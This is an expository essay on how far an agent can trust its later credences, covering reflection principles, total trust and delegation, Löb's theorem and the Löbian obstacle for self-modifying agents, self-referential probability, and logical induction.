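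She might also notice that she is about to buy the ticket on "even" and work out that the hand must be at an odd number. That reasoning doesn't help in Ahmed and Salow's version of the case, where she gets a slightly longer look when the number is odd. The longer look is enough to see exactly where the hand is, but she can't tell how long she has looked. She will then prefer the ticket on "odd" whatever happens, with a credence of 1 if the number is odd and 2/3 if it is even. She learns nothing from this preference because she knew beforehand that she would have it. But the ticket wins only half the time, so it is a bad buy at 60 cents.

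The clock-watcher's later credences are modest, because she won't know what they are. Reflection can't hold for a modest later self. Let p be a credence function she might have later, and let X be the proposition that p_later = p. Supposing X, she must be certain of X. The whole-function form of reflection requires her to adopt p on that supposition, so p must also give X a credence of 1. Reflection therefore requires her to be sure that her later self will be certain which credence function it has.

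Dorst argues in *Evidence* that reasonable people are often modest in a broader sense, because they doubt whether they have judged their evidence correctly. Suppose you and a colleague look at two spoons. You are confident that the top one is longer, and then you learn that she isn't. If you were certain that the evidence supported your confidence, you would conclude that she had misjudged it, and her opinion would give you no reason to change yours. But her opinion should make you less confident, so you should already have left open the possibility that your confidence was a mistake.

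### New Reflection and the anti-expert

Elga (2013), in *The puzzle of the unmarked clock and the new rational reflection principle*, proposed a replacement for reflection that allows modesty. Applied to a later self, New Reflection says that for every A and every possible credence function p,

P(A given p_later = p) = p(A given p_later = p).

When we suppose that p will be her credence function, we use information that a modest later self won't have. The right-hand side supplies that information, so she adopts the credence her later self would have after learning that p was its credence function. If the later self already knows that p is its credence function, the formula reduces to ordinary reflection.

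The clock-watcher satisfies New Reflection. Suppose that her later credences will be divided equally between 52, 53 and 54. She can infer tonight that the hand will be at 53. Her later self would infer the same if somebody told it what its credences were, but nobody will do so before it buys a ticket. New Reflection constrains what she thinks of the credences her later self would have if it were told, but hardly constrains what she thinks of the credences it will act on.

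In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) press this objection with a case like Samet's. The present self gives each of two states a credence of 1/2, while the later self is an anti-expert that always gives a credence of 0.8 to the wrong one. If the later self has to bet a dollar at even odds on one of the states, it will always lose, whereas the present self would break even on average. Yet New Reflection holds, because given the later self's credence function, both selves can work out which state is actual. The expectation form also holds, as in Samet's example. So neither principle is enough to justify letting the later self decide.

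### Total trust

Dorst and colleagues start from the decision itself. On their account, to defer to someone is to prefer giving that person power of attorney over any decision, on the understanding that the person will use her own credences and your values. They then look for the principle about credences that matches this preference. Write E(X) for the present expectation of a quantity X and E_later(X) for the later one. The present self totally trusts the later one if, for every quantity X and every threshold t,

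E(X given E_later(X) ≥ t) ≥ t.

If X is the value of the painting, for example, then the collector's current expectation of X, conditional on her later expectation being at least $60,000, must also be at least $60,000. The same holds with "at most" in place of "at least", because X can be any quantity, including the negative of another one.

The threshold allows for modesty. The coin-tosser from earlier will learn of heads if it happens, but will stay at 0.5 without realising it if the coin lands tails. If she supposes that her later credence in heads will be exactly 0.5, it follows that the coin landed tails, so her credence in heads should be 0 and reflection fails. If she supposes that it will be at least 0.5, which is certain, her credence stays at 0.5. If she supposes that it will be at least 0.9, she becomes certain of heads. Dorst explains the difference by noting that an exact figure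 may be the lowest possible one, and so may be evidence against the proposition, whereas learning that the figure is at least a certain value is never evidence against it in this way.

The central theorem of Dorst and colleagues is that, when there are finitely many possible states of the world, someone totally trusts a later self if and only if she would leave every decision to it.

One half of the proof constructs a decision that she wouldn't want to leave to her later self. If total trust fails, then for some X and t, her expectation of X, given that her later expectation of X is at least t, is some s below t. We can then offer a choice between X and a fixed sum c between s and t, with c close enough to t that her later self will choose X exactly when its expectation of X is at least t. If her later self chooses X, she expects to get s, which is less than c, and otherwise she gets c, so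 she expects to do better by taking c now.

The other half shows that if there is a decision she would rather make herself, total trust must fail. Let S be whatever the later self will choose, and suppose she expects some fixed option O to do better than S. (We can ignore ties between options.) A modest later self may be unsure what it will choose, so it too can compare a fixed option with S.

1. If total trust held, at least one of the later selves she might become would also expect O to do better than S. Otherwise she couldn't expect it herself.
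2. That later self expects its own favourite option to beat S by at least as much as O does.
3. Among all the possible later selves, take the one that expects its own favourite, A, to beat S by the largest margin, m. This margin is above zero.
4. Any later self that expects A to beat S by m must have A as its favourite too. If it preferred something else, it would expect that option to beat S by more than m, which is impossible.
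5. So whenever the later self expects A to beat S by at least m, it chooses A. In those cases S is A, and the true margin is 0.

The margin is therefore certain to be 0 conditional on its later expectation being at least m, and this contradicts total trust.

In an earlier paper Dorst had proposed a similar principle with thresholds for credences in propositions, including conditional credences, and conjectured that it was equivalent to preferring to delegate. A computer search found a counterexample with three possible states. The present self gives them credences of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27, and the later self's credences, depending on which state is actual, are:

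| Actual state | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The present self trusts this later self, in Dorst's sense, about every proposition. But the two can disagree about a bet that wins 29 dollars in state 1, loses 3 in state 2 and loses 13 in state 3. Whatever the state is, the later self will expect to gain at least 30 cents and so will accept the bet, while the present self expects to lose 26 cents. Trust about propositions doesn't ensure trust about a bet that combines several of them, so total trust has to cover every quantity.

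Preferring to delegate is also equivalent to being safe from exploitation by a bookie who must fix his offers in advance and let his customer decline them. This is why such a bookie couldn't exploit the coin-tosser.

### What a trustworthy later self must be like

Dorst and colleagues also work out which later credences a person can totally trust. Her present credence function must be an average of the ones she might have later. Each of those later functions must also be an average of the function it would become if her later self learned that she had it and the other functions that her later self thinks she might have instead.

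The coin-tosser's later self meets this condition. If the coin lands tails, its credence in heads will be 0.5. If it then learned which credence function it had, its credence in heads would fall to 0. The other function it considers possible gives heads a credence of 1, and 0.5 is halfway between the two. The anti-expert doesn't meet the condition. When the first state is actual, its credence in that state is 0.2. If it learned which credence function it had, this would rise to 1. The other function it considers possible gives the first state 0.8, so 0.2 is too low to be any average of the two.

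It follows that if one can totally trust a later self, then whenever that self is certain of something, it is also certain that it is certain of it. The clock-watcher does not meet this condition either. If the hand is at 52, she is certain that it is between 51 and 53, but she thinks it might be at 53, in which case she would not have ruled out 54.

This also answers the complaint that a real glance at the clock would probably make her most confident of the true position, with, say, a credence of 0.8 in 52 and 0.1 in each of its neighbours. She would then buy the right ticket on odd or even. Suppose, though, that someone offers her a bet that wins $5 if the hand is at 51 or 53, loses $1 if it is at 52, loses $40 if it is at 50 or 54, and otherwise pays nothing. If the hand is at 52, she expects to gain 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 dollars and accepts. If it is at 51 or 53, she sees a 0.1 chance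 of losing $40, so she expects to lose 10 cents and refuses. She also refuses if it is at 50 or 54. She therefore loses $1 if the hand is at 52 and otherwise neither wins nor loses, so the sharper glance makes her worth trusting about odd and even but not about everything.

### Trust and accuracy

Total trust has a third equivalent, stated in terms of accuracy rather than decisions. A measure of accuracy is strictly proper if everyone expects her own estimate to score better on it than any other particular number. The squared penalty is one example. Dorst and colleagues prove that someone totally trusts a later self about a quantity if and only if she expects its estimate of that quantity to be at least as accurate as her own on every strictly proper measure for estimates.

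A person can expect her later credence to do better on one strictly proper measure without expecting it to do better on every one. The excitable coin-watcher, who will jump to a credence of 0.7 in heads when she should move to 2/3, expects her later credence to do better on the squared penalty. If someone offers her a one-dollar ticket on heads for 69 cents, though, her later self will buy it whenever the coin is biased, at an expected loss of more than 2 cents, while tonight she would turn it down. Another strictly proper measure could give most of its weight to errors around 0.69, and she would expect her later credence to do worse by that measure.

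Benjamin Levinstein showed in 2019 that measures of the accuracy of credences in propositions lead only to trust about propositions. In the three-state counterexample, the present self expects the later one to be more accurate on every such measure. Dorst and colleagues therefore also measure the accuracy of estimates of quantities, such as the gain from the bet. On a measure that gives most of its weight to errors close to zero, the present self expects its own estimate of that gain to be more accurate than the later self's, with an inaccuracy of 1.082 compared with 1.107.

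Some philosophers hold that the squared penalty is the only correct measure of accuracy. If they are right, someone can expect her later self to be more accurate and still have good reason not to let it decide. Dorst and colleagues take this as some support for allowing many measures, since it seems natural to explain why we prefer someone's decisions by how accurate we expect her opinions to be.

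### Trust about some questions only

Total trust covers every decision, including those that depend on what the later self's credences will be. If the later self knows its own credences, total trust is equivalent to reflection, for the reason illustrated by the example of the overconfident manager. But few decisions depend on anyone's credences in that way. Usually a person wants to know whether she can leave a bet on rain or a hiring decision to her later self.

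For a single proposition A, the condition is that, for every threshold t, her credence in A is at least t given that p_later(A) is at least t, and at most t given that p_later(A) is at most t. Unlike the overconfident manager, a cautious manager will adjust too little after the interview, to a credence in A of 0.6 or 0.4, with equal probability, when the right figures would be 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. Both managers now have a credence of 0.5 in A, and both violate the conditional form of reflection. The table shows what each expects to gain, in cents, from an offer of a one-dollar ticket on A at three prices.

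| Price of the ticket | Either manager decides now | Cautious manager decides later | Overconfident manager decides later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 50 cents | 0 | 15 | 5 |
| 70 cents | 0 | 0 | −5 |

At a price of 50 cents, for example, the cautious manager will buy the ticket only if her credence is 0.6. She thinks there is an even chance of this, and the ticket will then really be worth 80 cents, so she expects to gain half of 30 cents, or 15 cents.

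The cautious manager never expects to lose by waiting, whatever the price. Her later self will sometimes miss a good bet but will never make one that she thinks worse than what she could do tonight. The overconfident manager gains by waiting if the price is between 40 and 60 cents. But at 70 cents, her later self will buy a ticket worth 60 cents whenever the interview goes well, and at 30 cents it will refuse one worth 40 cents whenever the interview goes badly. She can't safely leave the bet to her later self unless she knows roughly what the price will be.

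Even the cautious manager shouldn't trust her later self about everything. If someone will offer her a ticket on A for 70 cents only when her later credence in A is 0.6, she should accept in advance, because her later self will turn it down.

*Deference and Delegation*, a series of online posts by Levinstein and colleagues (2025), presents these ideas informally. *Local Trust*, the post on trust that is limited to some questions, gives an example in which a forecaster's errors don't all lean the same way. Alice gives one of four probabilities of rain:

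| Alice's forecast | How often she gives it | How often it then rains |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

Someone who knows these figures has a credence of 0.4 in rain. If she learns that Alice's forecast is exactly 75 per cent, she should move to 0.7, so she doesn't reflect Alice's opinions. But if she learns only that the forecast is at least 75 per cent, she should move to 0.75, because the days when Alice is rightly certain make up for Alice's slight overconfidence on the other days. For every other threshold too, learning that the forecast is at least that high should leave her with a credence at least that high, so she trusts Alice about rain.

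In a comment on the post, a reader asked whether this makes the listener more of an expert than Alice on how reliable Alice is. The reply was that it does, since Alice is an expert only on rain. In a more extreme case from the same reply, a forecaster always gives 0.6 or 0.4, and the listener becomes certain of the answer on hearing either number. The listener would rather bet with the forecaster's credences than with her own present ones, even though she thinks the forecaster is far too cautious.

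It is less clear how far these results extend to questions with more than two answers. Dorst and colleagues proved that anyone who would leave every decision about a question to someone else must totally trust that person about it. They only conjectured the converse.

A listener who trusts Alice in this way can still do better by hearing the forecast and deciding for herself. Suppose she can pay 72 cents for a ticket that pays one dollar if it rains. With a credence of 0.4 in rain, she would refuse it and gain nothing. Alice would buy it whenever her forecast was 75 or 100 per cent. This would lose an average of 2 cents when the forecast was 75 per cent and gain 28 cents when it was 100 per cent, so the listener expects to gain about 1.2 cents by letting Alice decide. If she could hear the forecast before deciding, she would buy only when it was 100 per cent, and would expect to gain about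 1.9 cents.

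## Self-reference: Löb's theorem and probabilities about one's own probabilities

The listener has a record of Alice's forecasts and can use it to decide how far to trust her. An agent that hands a decision to a stronger reasoner may have no such record, so it needs a general argument that its successor's conclusions will be right. Löb's theorem prevents an agent that acts only on proofs from arguing that its successor will be right because the successor reasons by the same sound rules. An agent that uses probabilities can avoid this obstacle, but it can also form sentences about its later credences for which reflection must fail.

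### An agent that acts only on proofs

Suppose a computer program controls the gates of a dam. Its goal, G, is that the dam never overflows, and it takes an action b only after proving "if b, then G". Its proofs use a formal system T, a fixed set of axioms and rules that includes ordinary arithmetic. Logicians can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so T can express claims about what T proves. □P means "T proves P".

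A system is sound if everything it proves is true. For a single sentence P, this amounts to □P → P, or "if T proves P, then P". One might expect T to prove this for every P, but according to Löb's theorem (1955) it does so only when it also proves P itself. Demski and Garrabrant write the theorem in symbols as

□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses Kurt Gödel's method for constructing self-referential sentences to build a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T proves L, then P". Suppose that T proves □P → P.

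1. If T proved L, it could check that proof and so prove □L as well. From L and □L together, P follows. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
2. Combining this with □P → P, T proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so T proves L.
4. T can check that proof too, so it proves □L. By step 2, it proves P.

If P is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then □P → P is equivalent to the claim that T is consistent. Löb's theorem therefore implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

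Because of the theorem, an agent can go wrong even when reasoning about its own next action. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that one choice would bring more than the other, and it takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 would bring more. Let P be "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If P were provable, the program would find the proof and take the $5. The first half of P would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true. So a proof of P would make P true. The program can prove this about itself, so by Löb's theorem P is provable, and the program takes the $5 if it has enough time to find the proof.

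Now suppose the dam program considers handing the gates to a successor that also uses T and also acts only on proofs. The successor will respond to floods that the program can't foresee, so the program has to approve it on general grounds:

1. The successor will do b only if T proves "if b, then G".
2. T is sound, so if T proves "if b, then G", this is true.
3. So whatever the successor does, the dam will never overflow.

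To use this argument, the program must prove the second step in T, which means proving □(b → G) → (b → G) for every action b. By Löb's theorem, T then proves b → G for every action b, even when b is keeping all the gates shut during a flood. A system that let the program approve its successor in this way would thus permit the successor to do anything. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

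The program has found no fault in its successor. If it kept control of the gates, it would act on tomorrow's proofs in T. But it can't accept today that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true, so it lacks a counterpart of reflection for proofs. By Vinge's principle, it can't avoid the problem by checking a more capable successor's actions one by one.

### Weaker successors and the button that nobody presses

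A system can prove the soundness of a weaker one. ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, proves that everything provable in ordinary arithmetic is true, so a program that uses ZFC could approve a successor that uses arithmetic. But that successor could approve only a program with a still weaker system, and a finite sequence of such systems eventually runs out. A program that expected to rewrite itself a thousand times would need a sequence of a thousand successively weaker systems from the start.

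Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed an infinite sequence of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves the soundness of the next. The systems are consistent, but Fallenstein notes in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that they are not sound.

The procrastination paradox explains why. Imagine an endless line of agents, one for each day, where agent i uses system Tᵢ. All of them want somebody to press a certain button, and none of them minds when it happens. Each agent spends an hour looking for a proof that a later agent will press the button, and presses it if the search fails. Agent i can reason as follows:

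1. If agent i + 1 finds no such proof, it will press the button.
2. If it finds one, a later agent will press the button, because the system it uses is sound.
3. Either way, some agent after me will press it.

Agent i was looking for this proof, so it does not press the button. Every other agent does the same, so no agent ever presses it. Each system in the sequence has therefore proved something false.

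In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a general theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. If each system in an infinite series extends arithmetic and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. A model is a structure in which the axioms hold, and a nonstandard model of arithmetic contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number. In such a model, an agent does press the button, but on a day numbered by one of these extras, so in a world where days have ordinary numbers, the agent never presses it.

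In the comments on the online post *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, readers question how much this matters. One points out that the agents' reasoning is an induction without a base case. If there were a last agent, it could not prove that anyone would press the button after it, so it would press the button itself. Another finds it hard to worry about problems that arise only over an infinite future. The reply is that a human sees at once that the way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory that doesn't yield this conclusion fails to capture how people reason about such cases.

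Fallenstein suggested requiring that sufficiently late actions make only a small difference to the outcome's value. Suppose that pressing the button on day t is worth 0.9 to the power t. Pressing it on day 0 is worth 1, while leaving it to somebody else is worth at most 0.9, so the first agent presses it. But one commenter asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually died out could be almost as good as one that lasted forever, provided it lasted long enough. The remedy doesn't cover the goals of anyone who thinks it couldn't.

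Fallenstein's own note offers a different remedy, a ladder on which each system proves only that the next is consistent. Tₙ consists of ordinary arithmetic and one further axiom:

If the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

For any particular n, Tₙ can prove by calculation that n encodes no such proof, and therefore that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent. It can't do this for all n at once, since that would require proving that ZFC is consistent.

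These systems are sound if ZFC is consistent. To show first that they are consistent, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction. The extra axiom of Tₙ then adds nothing to arithmetic, Tₙ₋₁ adds only that arithmetic is consistent, and so on up to T₀. ZFC can prove that all these systems are consistent in this case. It can therefore prove that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent. If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify this and would then prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ and every system below it are consistent too, and the extra axioms are all true.

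The consistency of the next system, Tₙ₊₁, is enough for the dam program's goal. Suppose Tₙ₊₁ proved that the dam never overflows, but the dam did overflow at some time. If a computer could simulate the world up to that time, Tₙ₊₁ could also prove by calculation that the dam overflows. It would then prove both a claim and its denial, which a consistent system can't do. Fallenstein's example of such a goal is "do not destroy the world". The argument doesn't cover the goal that somebody eventually presses a button, because no simulation up to a particular day could show that nobody ever will.

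One standard measure of a formal system's strength is its proof-theoretic ordinal, a kind of generalised number. A sequence of ordinals can't decrease forever, so the systems on this ladder eventually stop getting weaker by this measure and all have the same ordinal from then on. A program that starts at that point can have any number of successors whose systems are about as strong as its own.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) shows that, in one model based on formal logic, naive ways of letting an agent trust its future versions lead either to the Löbian obstacle or to endless procrastination. MIRI notes that the positive results apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which take any action that is good enough. The dam program is a satisficer because it takes any action it can prove safe, without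 comparing safe actions.

### A sentence about tomorrow's credence

Few agents can wait for proofs before they act, so we need to know whether probabilities make it easier to trust a later self. Self-reference causes problems for probabilities too. One example is the sentence B, defined as "tomorrow my credence in B will be below 1/2".

Suppose a woman gives some positive credence to the proposition that p_later(B) = r. If r is below 1/2, then B is true on that supposition, so her conditional credence in B should be 1. If r is 1/2 or more, B is false, so her conditional credence should be 0. Her conditional credence should therefore differ from r in both cases. The conditional form of reflection fails for every later credence she thinks possible, even though she doesn't expect to be drunk, forgetful or mistaken about the evidence.

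The expectation form can still hold. Suppose she thinks that her later credence in B is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75. B will be true in the first case and false in the second, so her present credence in B is 1/2, which is also her expected later credence. But in both cases her later self will be 0.75 confident of the wrong answer, much like Samet's misguided later self, who is always 2/3 confident of the wrong state.

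She also cannot leave a bet on B to her later self. Suppose someone will offer a ticket that pays one dollar if B is true, at a price of 50 cents, and her later self will buy it if its credence in B is at least 1/2. If it buys the ticket, B is false and it loses 50 cents. If it doesn't, B is true and it misses a 50-cent gain. She would do better to refuse the ticket in advance, or to buy it now if she is sure that her later credence will be below 1/2. The threshold principles behind total trust fail here as well, because B is false if her later credence in it is at least 1/2 and true if it is lower.

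This may look like a trick of language, and van Fraassen's arguments didn't depend on such sentences, since his bettor considered only whether a horse would win. A defender of his view could restrict reflection to propositions whose truth doesn't depend on one's later credence in them. This restriction would make no difference to a weather forecaster.

But ordinary propositions can have the same structure as B. Suppose a coach thinks that confident players grow careless. He will pick a player for the afternoon's match if and only if her credence at noon that he will pick her is below 1/2. He is very good at judging what her credence is. At breakfast, she can't satisfy the conditional form of reflection for the proposition that he will pick her.

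She has a problem at noon too. If she knows the coach's rule and knows that her credence is 0.4, she can infer that he will pick her, and so raise her credence to 1. But at 1 she can infer that he won't. She can have a coherent credence at noon only if she is unsure what it is or how the coach will respond to it. The derivation of reflection from conditionalization still stands, because it assumed that she could list beforehand what she might learn and be certain what credence each possibility would produce. Here no such list leads to a credence that she could know and keep.

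An artificial agent that reasons about its own program can't avoid self-referential sentences by banning them. If it can do arithmetic and describe how it calculates its credences, Gödel's method will produce a sentence equivalent to a claim about the agent's credence in that same sentence.

### Knowing one's own probabilities to within any margin

Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own truth predicate. If it did, it could express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", which would be true if and only if it wasn't. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked whether a language could at least contain its own probability function. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), which announced their result, described it as a "loophole" in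 Tarski's theorem.

Here P assigns a probability to every sentence of a language, and the language has a symbol for P itself. To count as coherent, P must meet three conditions, which *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* sets out. Every tautology has probability 1, every contradiction has probability 0, and for any two sentences φ and ψ,

P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not-ψ).

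Here 'φ' is the name of the sentence φ. P(φ) is the probability that P assigns to φ, and P('φ') is the expression for that probability within the language. An agent whose credence function is P might be wrong about the value of P(φ), just as the collector might believe that her conditional credence was 0.8 when it was really 0.6.

The natural requirement is that the agent should know its own credences. If P(φ) = r, then P should give probability 1 to the sentence "P('φ') = r". No coherent function can do this for every sentence. Let G be equivalent to "P('G') < 1/2", so that it concerns today's credence as B concerned tomorrow's. P(G) must have some value, but each possibility leads to a contradiction:

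| If P(G) is | The agent is certain that | So P(G) must be |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | P('G') is below 1/2, and G is true | 1 |
| exactly 1/2 | P('G') is exactly 1/2, and G is false | 0 |
| above 1/2 | P('G') is above 1/2, and G is false | 0 |

Christiano and his colleagues therefore weakened the requirement slightly. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1.

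The agent now needs to know each of its credences only to within any positive margin, however small. If its credence in rain is 0.7, it must be certain that this credence lies between 0.69 and 0.71, between 0.699 and 0.701, and so on, but it needn't be certain that the credence is exactly 0.7.

This is enough to deal with G, because the middle row of the table no longer leads to a contradiction, although the first and last rows still do. If P(G) = 1/2, the agent is certain that P('G') is extremely close to 1/2. But it can still give probability 1/2 to P('G') being slightly below 1/2, which would make G true, and probability 1/2 to P('G') being at least 1/2.

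The strict inequalities matter. A reader of the *Walkthrough* pointed out that it had misstated the requirement by writing a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b in its first half. Under that version, if a and b were both 1/2, an agent with a credence of exactly 1/2 would have to be certain that its credence was strictly between 1/2 and 1/2.

A single function can handle all the awkward sentences at once, but this needs its own proof, which uses a fixed-point argument. Given a coherent function P, call a coherent function Q acceptable for P if Q gives probability 1 to every sentence "a < P('φ') < b" that is true of P. The aim is to find a P that is acceptable for itself.

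1. Every P has at least one acceptable Q. We can interpret the symbol for P as standing for the numbers that P actually assigns, and let Q give probability 1 to every sentence that is true on this interpretation and 0 to the rest.
2. Any mixture of two acceptable functions is acceptable, because the average of 1 and 1 is 1.
3. Acceptability survives limits. Suppose that P₁, P₂, ... approach P, that Q₁, Q₂, ... approach Q, and that each Qᵢ is acceptable for Pᵢ. If P(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then so does Pᵢ(φ) from some point on. From that point, Qᵢ gives probability 1 to "a < P('φ') < b", and therefore so does Q.
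4. Under these conditions, a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some P is acceptable for itself.

The sentence G shows the idea in one dimension. The horizontal axis of a graph shows the probability that P gives to G, and the vertical axis shows the probabilities that an acceptable Q can give to G. The graph is level at 1 to the left of 1/2 and level at 0 to the right. At 1/2, Q can give G any probability from 0 to 1, so a vertical line joins the two levels and crosses the diagonal where both probabilities are 1/2. Under the exact requirement, Q can only give G probability 0 at 1/2, so the graph jumps from 1 to 0 without touching the diagonal. Step 3 of the proof then also fails at 1/2, because a sequence of probabilities can approach 1/2 without equalling it.

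### What the small margins cost

The margins can be as small as one likes, but the agent still ends up with beliefs about its own probabilities that no ordinary number can satisfy. Let G₁ be equivalent to "P('G₁') < 1". If P(G₁) were below 1, the agent would be certain of this and so certain of G₁, which is a contradiction. So P(G₁) = 1. The agent is therefore certain that P('G₁') is below 1, but it is also certain that P('G₁') is above 0.9, above 0.99, above 0.999 and so on.

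*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this example to prove a general limit. Any coherent function that extends arithmetic and meets the open-interval requirement must give probability 0 to every set of standard theories, meaning theories that are true of the ordinary whole numbers. This limit is much like the one in the procrastination theorem, where the systems could trust one another only if they had nonstandard models.

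Leitgeb (2008) had found a similar limit in *On the Probabilistic Convention T*. Leitgeb's theory of truth requires a person to have the same credence in a sentence as in the claim that the sentence is true. The theory is consistent even for a language with its own truth predicate, as long as credences need only be finitely additive, meaning that they must add up over finite lists of mutually exclusive claims but not over infinite ones. The consistency proof depends on dropping the requirement for infinite lists, as did the lottery in which every whole number was equally likely.

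Another way out is to let some sentences have no exact probability. Campbell-Moore's *How to express self-referential probability* adapts a method that Saul Kripke devised for truth. Kripke first assigns truth values to sentences that depend only on ordinary facts, then to sentences that depend on those, and continues until nothing changes. The liar sentence never receives a truth value. In Campbell-Moore's version, a sentence about its own probability may likewise receive only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1.

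Campbell-Moore also argues for rewording the principle that an agent knows its own probabilities. The reworded principle would apply when it is *true* that P('φ') is at least r, using a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name. This version is consistent with the theory because it imposes no requirement when the claim about P('φ') has no truth value. The approach resembles van Fraassen's treatment of vague opinions and has a similar drawback. A probability range from 0 to 1 avoids contradiction but doesn't help the agent decide whether to buy a ticket on G.

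*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) approaches the subject through David Kaplan and Richard Montague's paradox about knowledge and necessity. The version for knowledge uses the sentence "nobody knows this sentence". If knowledge implies truth, then anyone who knew the sentence would make it false, so nobody can know it. But that is what the sentence states, so we have proved it and therefore seem to know it. The usual theories respond by dropping either the assumption that knowledge implies truth or the rule that we know whatever we have proved. Subjective probability has an advantage here, since being certain of something doesn't make it true. The paper therefore gives reasons for both worry and cautious hope.

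### From present probabilities to later ones

The 2013 theorem doesn't make the agent satisfy van Fraassen's principle, even for its present credences. When P(G) is 1/2, the agent gives probability 1/2 to P('G') being below 1/2, and conditional on that, its credence in G is 1. The theorem ensures that the agent is almost exactly right about its credences, but not that it would adopt any credence it supposed itself to have.

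The theorem also shows only that a suitable function exists. If that function gives probability 1 to the axioms of arithmetic, no program could calculate it, even roughly. The function must then give probability 1 to every sentence arithmetic proves and 0 to every sentence arithmetic refutes, and no program can tell the two apart in every case. A real reasoner can at best approach such probabilities as it keeps thinking, the way logical inductors' credences in sentences like G approach 1/2.

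Still, probabilities remove one barrier. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. For example, let A be "the coin landed heads", and suppose that the agent's credence in A is 1/2. By the open-interval requirement, the agent is certain that this credence is below 0.9. It is therefore also certain of "if P('A') is at least 0.9, then A", since it is certain that the first part is false. If Löb's theorem carried over, the agent would have to be certain of heads, but its credence is still 1/2. A consistent proof system can't establish "if A is provable, then A" by ruling out the first part, because proving that any sentence is unprovable would amount to proving its own consistency.

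*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic*, a 2014 post, grew out of an attempt to analyse sentences such as "this sentence is probably true". Löb's theorem settles the corresponding question for a proof system T. If H is equivalent to "T proves H", then T trivially proves □H → H, so by Löb's theorem it proves H. Now let H be equivalent to "P('H') > 1/2". An agent with credence 1 in H is certain that its credence is above 1/2, and therefore that H is true. An agent with credence 0 is certain that its credence is below 1/2, and therefore that H is false. The open-interval requirement allows either credence, so two agents with otherwise similar beliefs could disagree completely about H without either making a mistake.

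Armstrong's observation means that Löb's theorem doesn't stop a probabilistic agent from approving a successor that reasons as it does, but the observation gives the agent no reason to approve one. Demski and colleagues note that Armstrong didn't prove that such agents would preserve their properties in later versions, and sketch theorems to this effect for agents that maximise expected utility.

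A probabilistic agent can also put things off forever. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* recasts the button problem using a reflective oracle, an idealised device derived from the 2013 logic. The oracle answers questions about whether a program's probability of giving a certain output is above or below a threshold, even if the program consults the same oracle. If the probability equals the threshold, the oracle may give either answer. In the post, agent i must press the button if the probability that a later agent will press it is below 1, and otherwise may either press it or not.

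Suppose the probability that agent i or a later agent will press the button were below 1. Then the probability that a later agent will press it would also be below 1, so agent i would have to press it. But that would make the first probability 1, which is a contradiction. So at every stage, the probability that the current agent or a later one will press the button must be 1. No agent then has to press it, and the oracle's answers are consistent even if nobody ever does. According to the post, a similar argument shows that Christiano's probabilistic logic fails the same test.

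## How logical inductors trust their later beliefs

People change their minds by thinking as well as by getting new evidence. Suppose a student knows how to calculate the 87,653rd digit of pi but hasn't done so. A credence of 1/10 that the digit is a 7 seems sensible. If she calculates it, her credence will move to 0 or 1 without her having observed anything new about the outside world.

The laws of probability rule out her credence of 1/10. If the digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic alone, so even "1 + 1 = 2" implies it. A person's credence in a claim can't be lower than her credence in something that implies it, so she would have to be as sure that the digit is a 7 as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, her credence would have to be 0. An agent that obeys these laws already has the credence it would reach by calculating, so conditionalizing on the result wouldn't change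 it.

A bookie who has calculated the digit can also guarantee himself a profit from the student. If the digit isn't 7, he sells her a one-dollar ticket on 7 for 10 cents. By the usual betting standard, she would be irrational because she doesn't know a fact about pi.

The statistician Leonard Savage asked in 1967 how to represent the uncertainty of someone who can learn just by thinking. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, propose to keep the usual standard of coherence and measure how far a person falls short of it by the rate at which a bookie could make a sure profit from her. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, replace that standard, requiring only that nobody with limited computing power can make unlimited money from the reasoner. A reasoner that meets this requirement comes to trust its later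 credences, although it can't yet calculate them.

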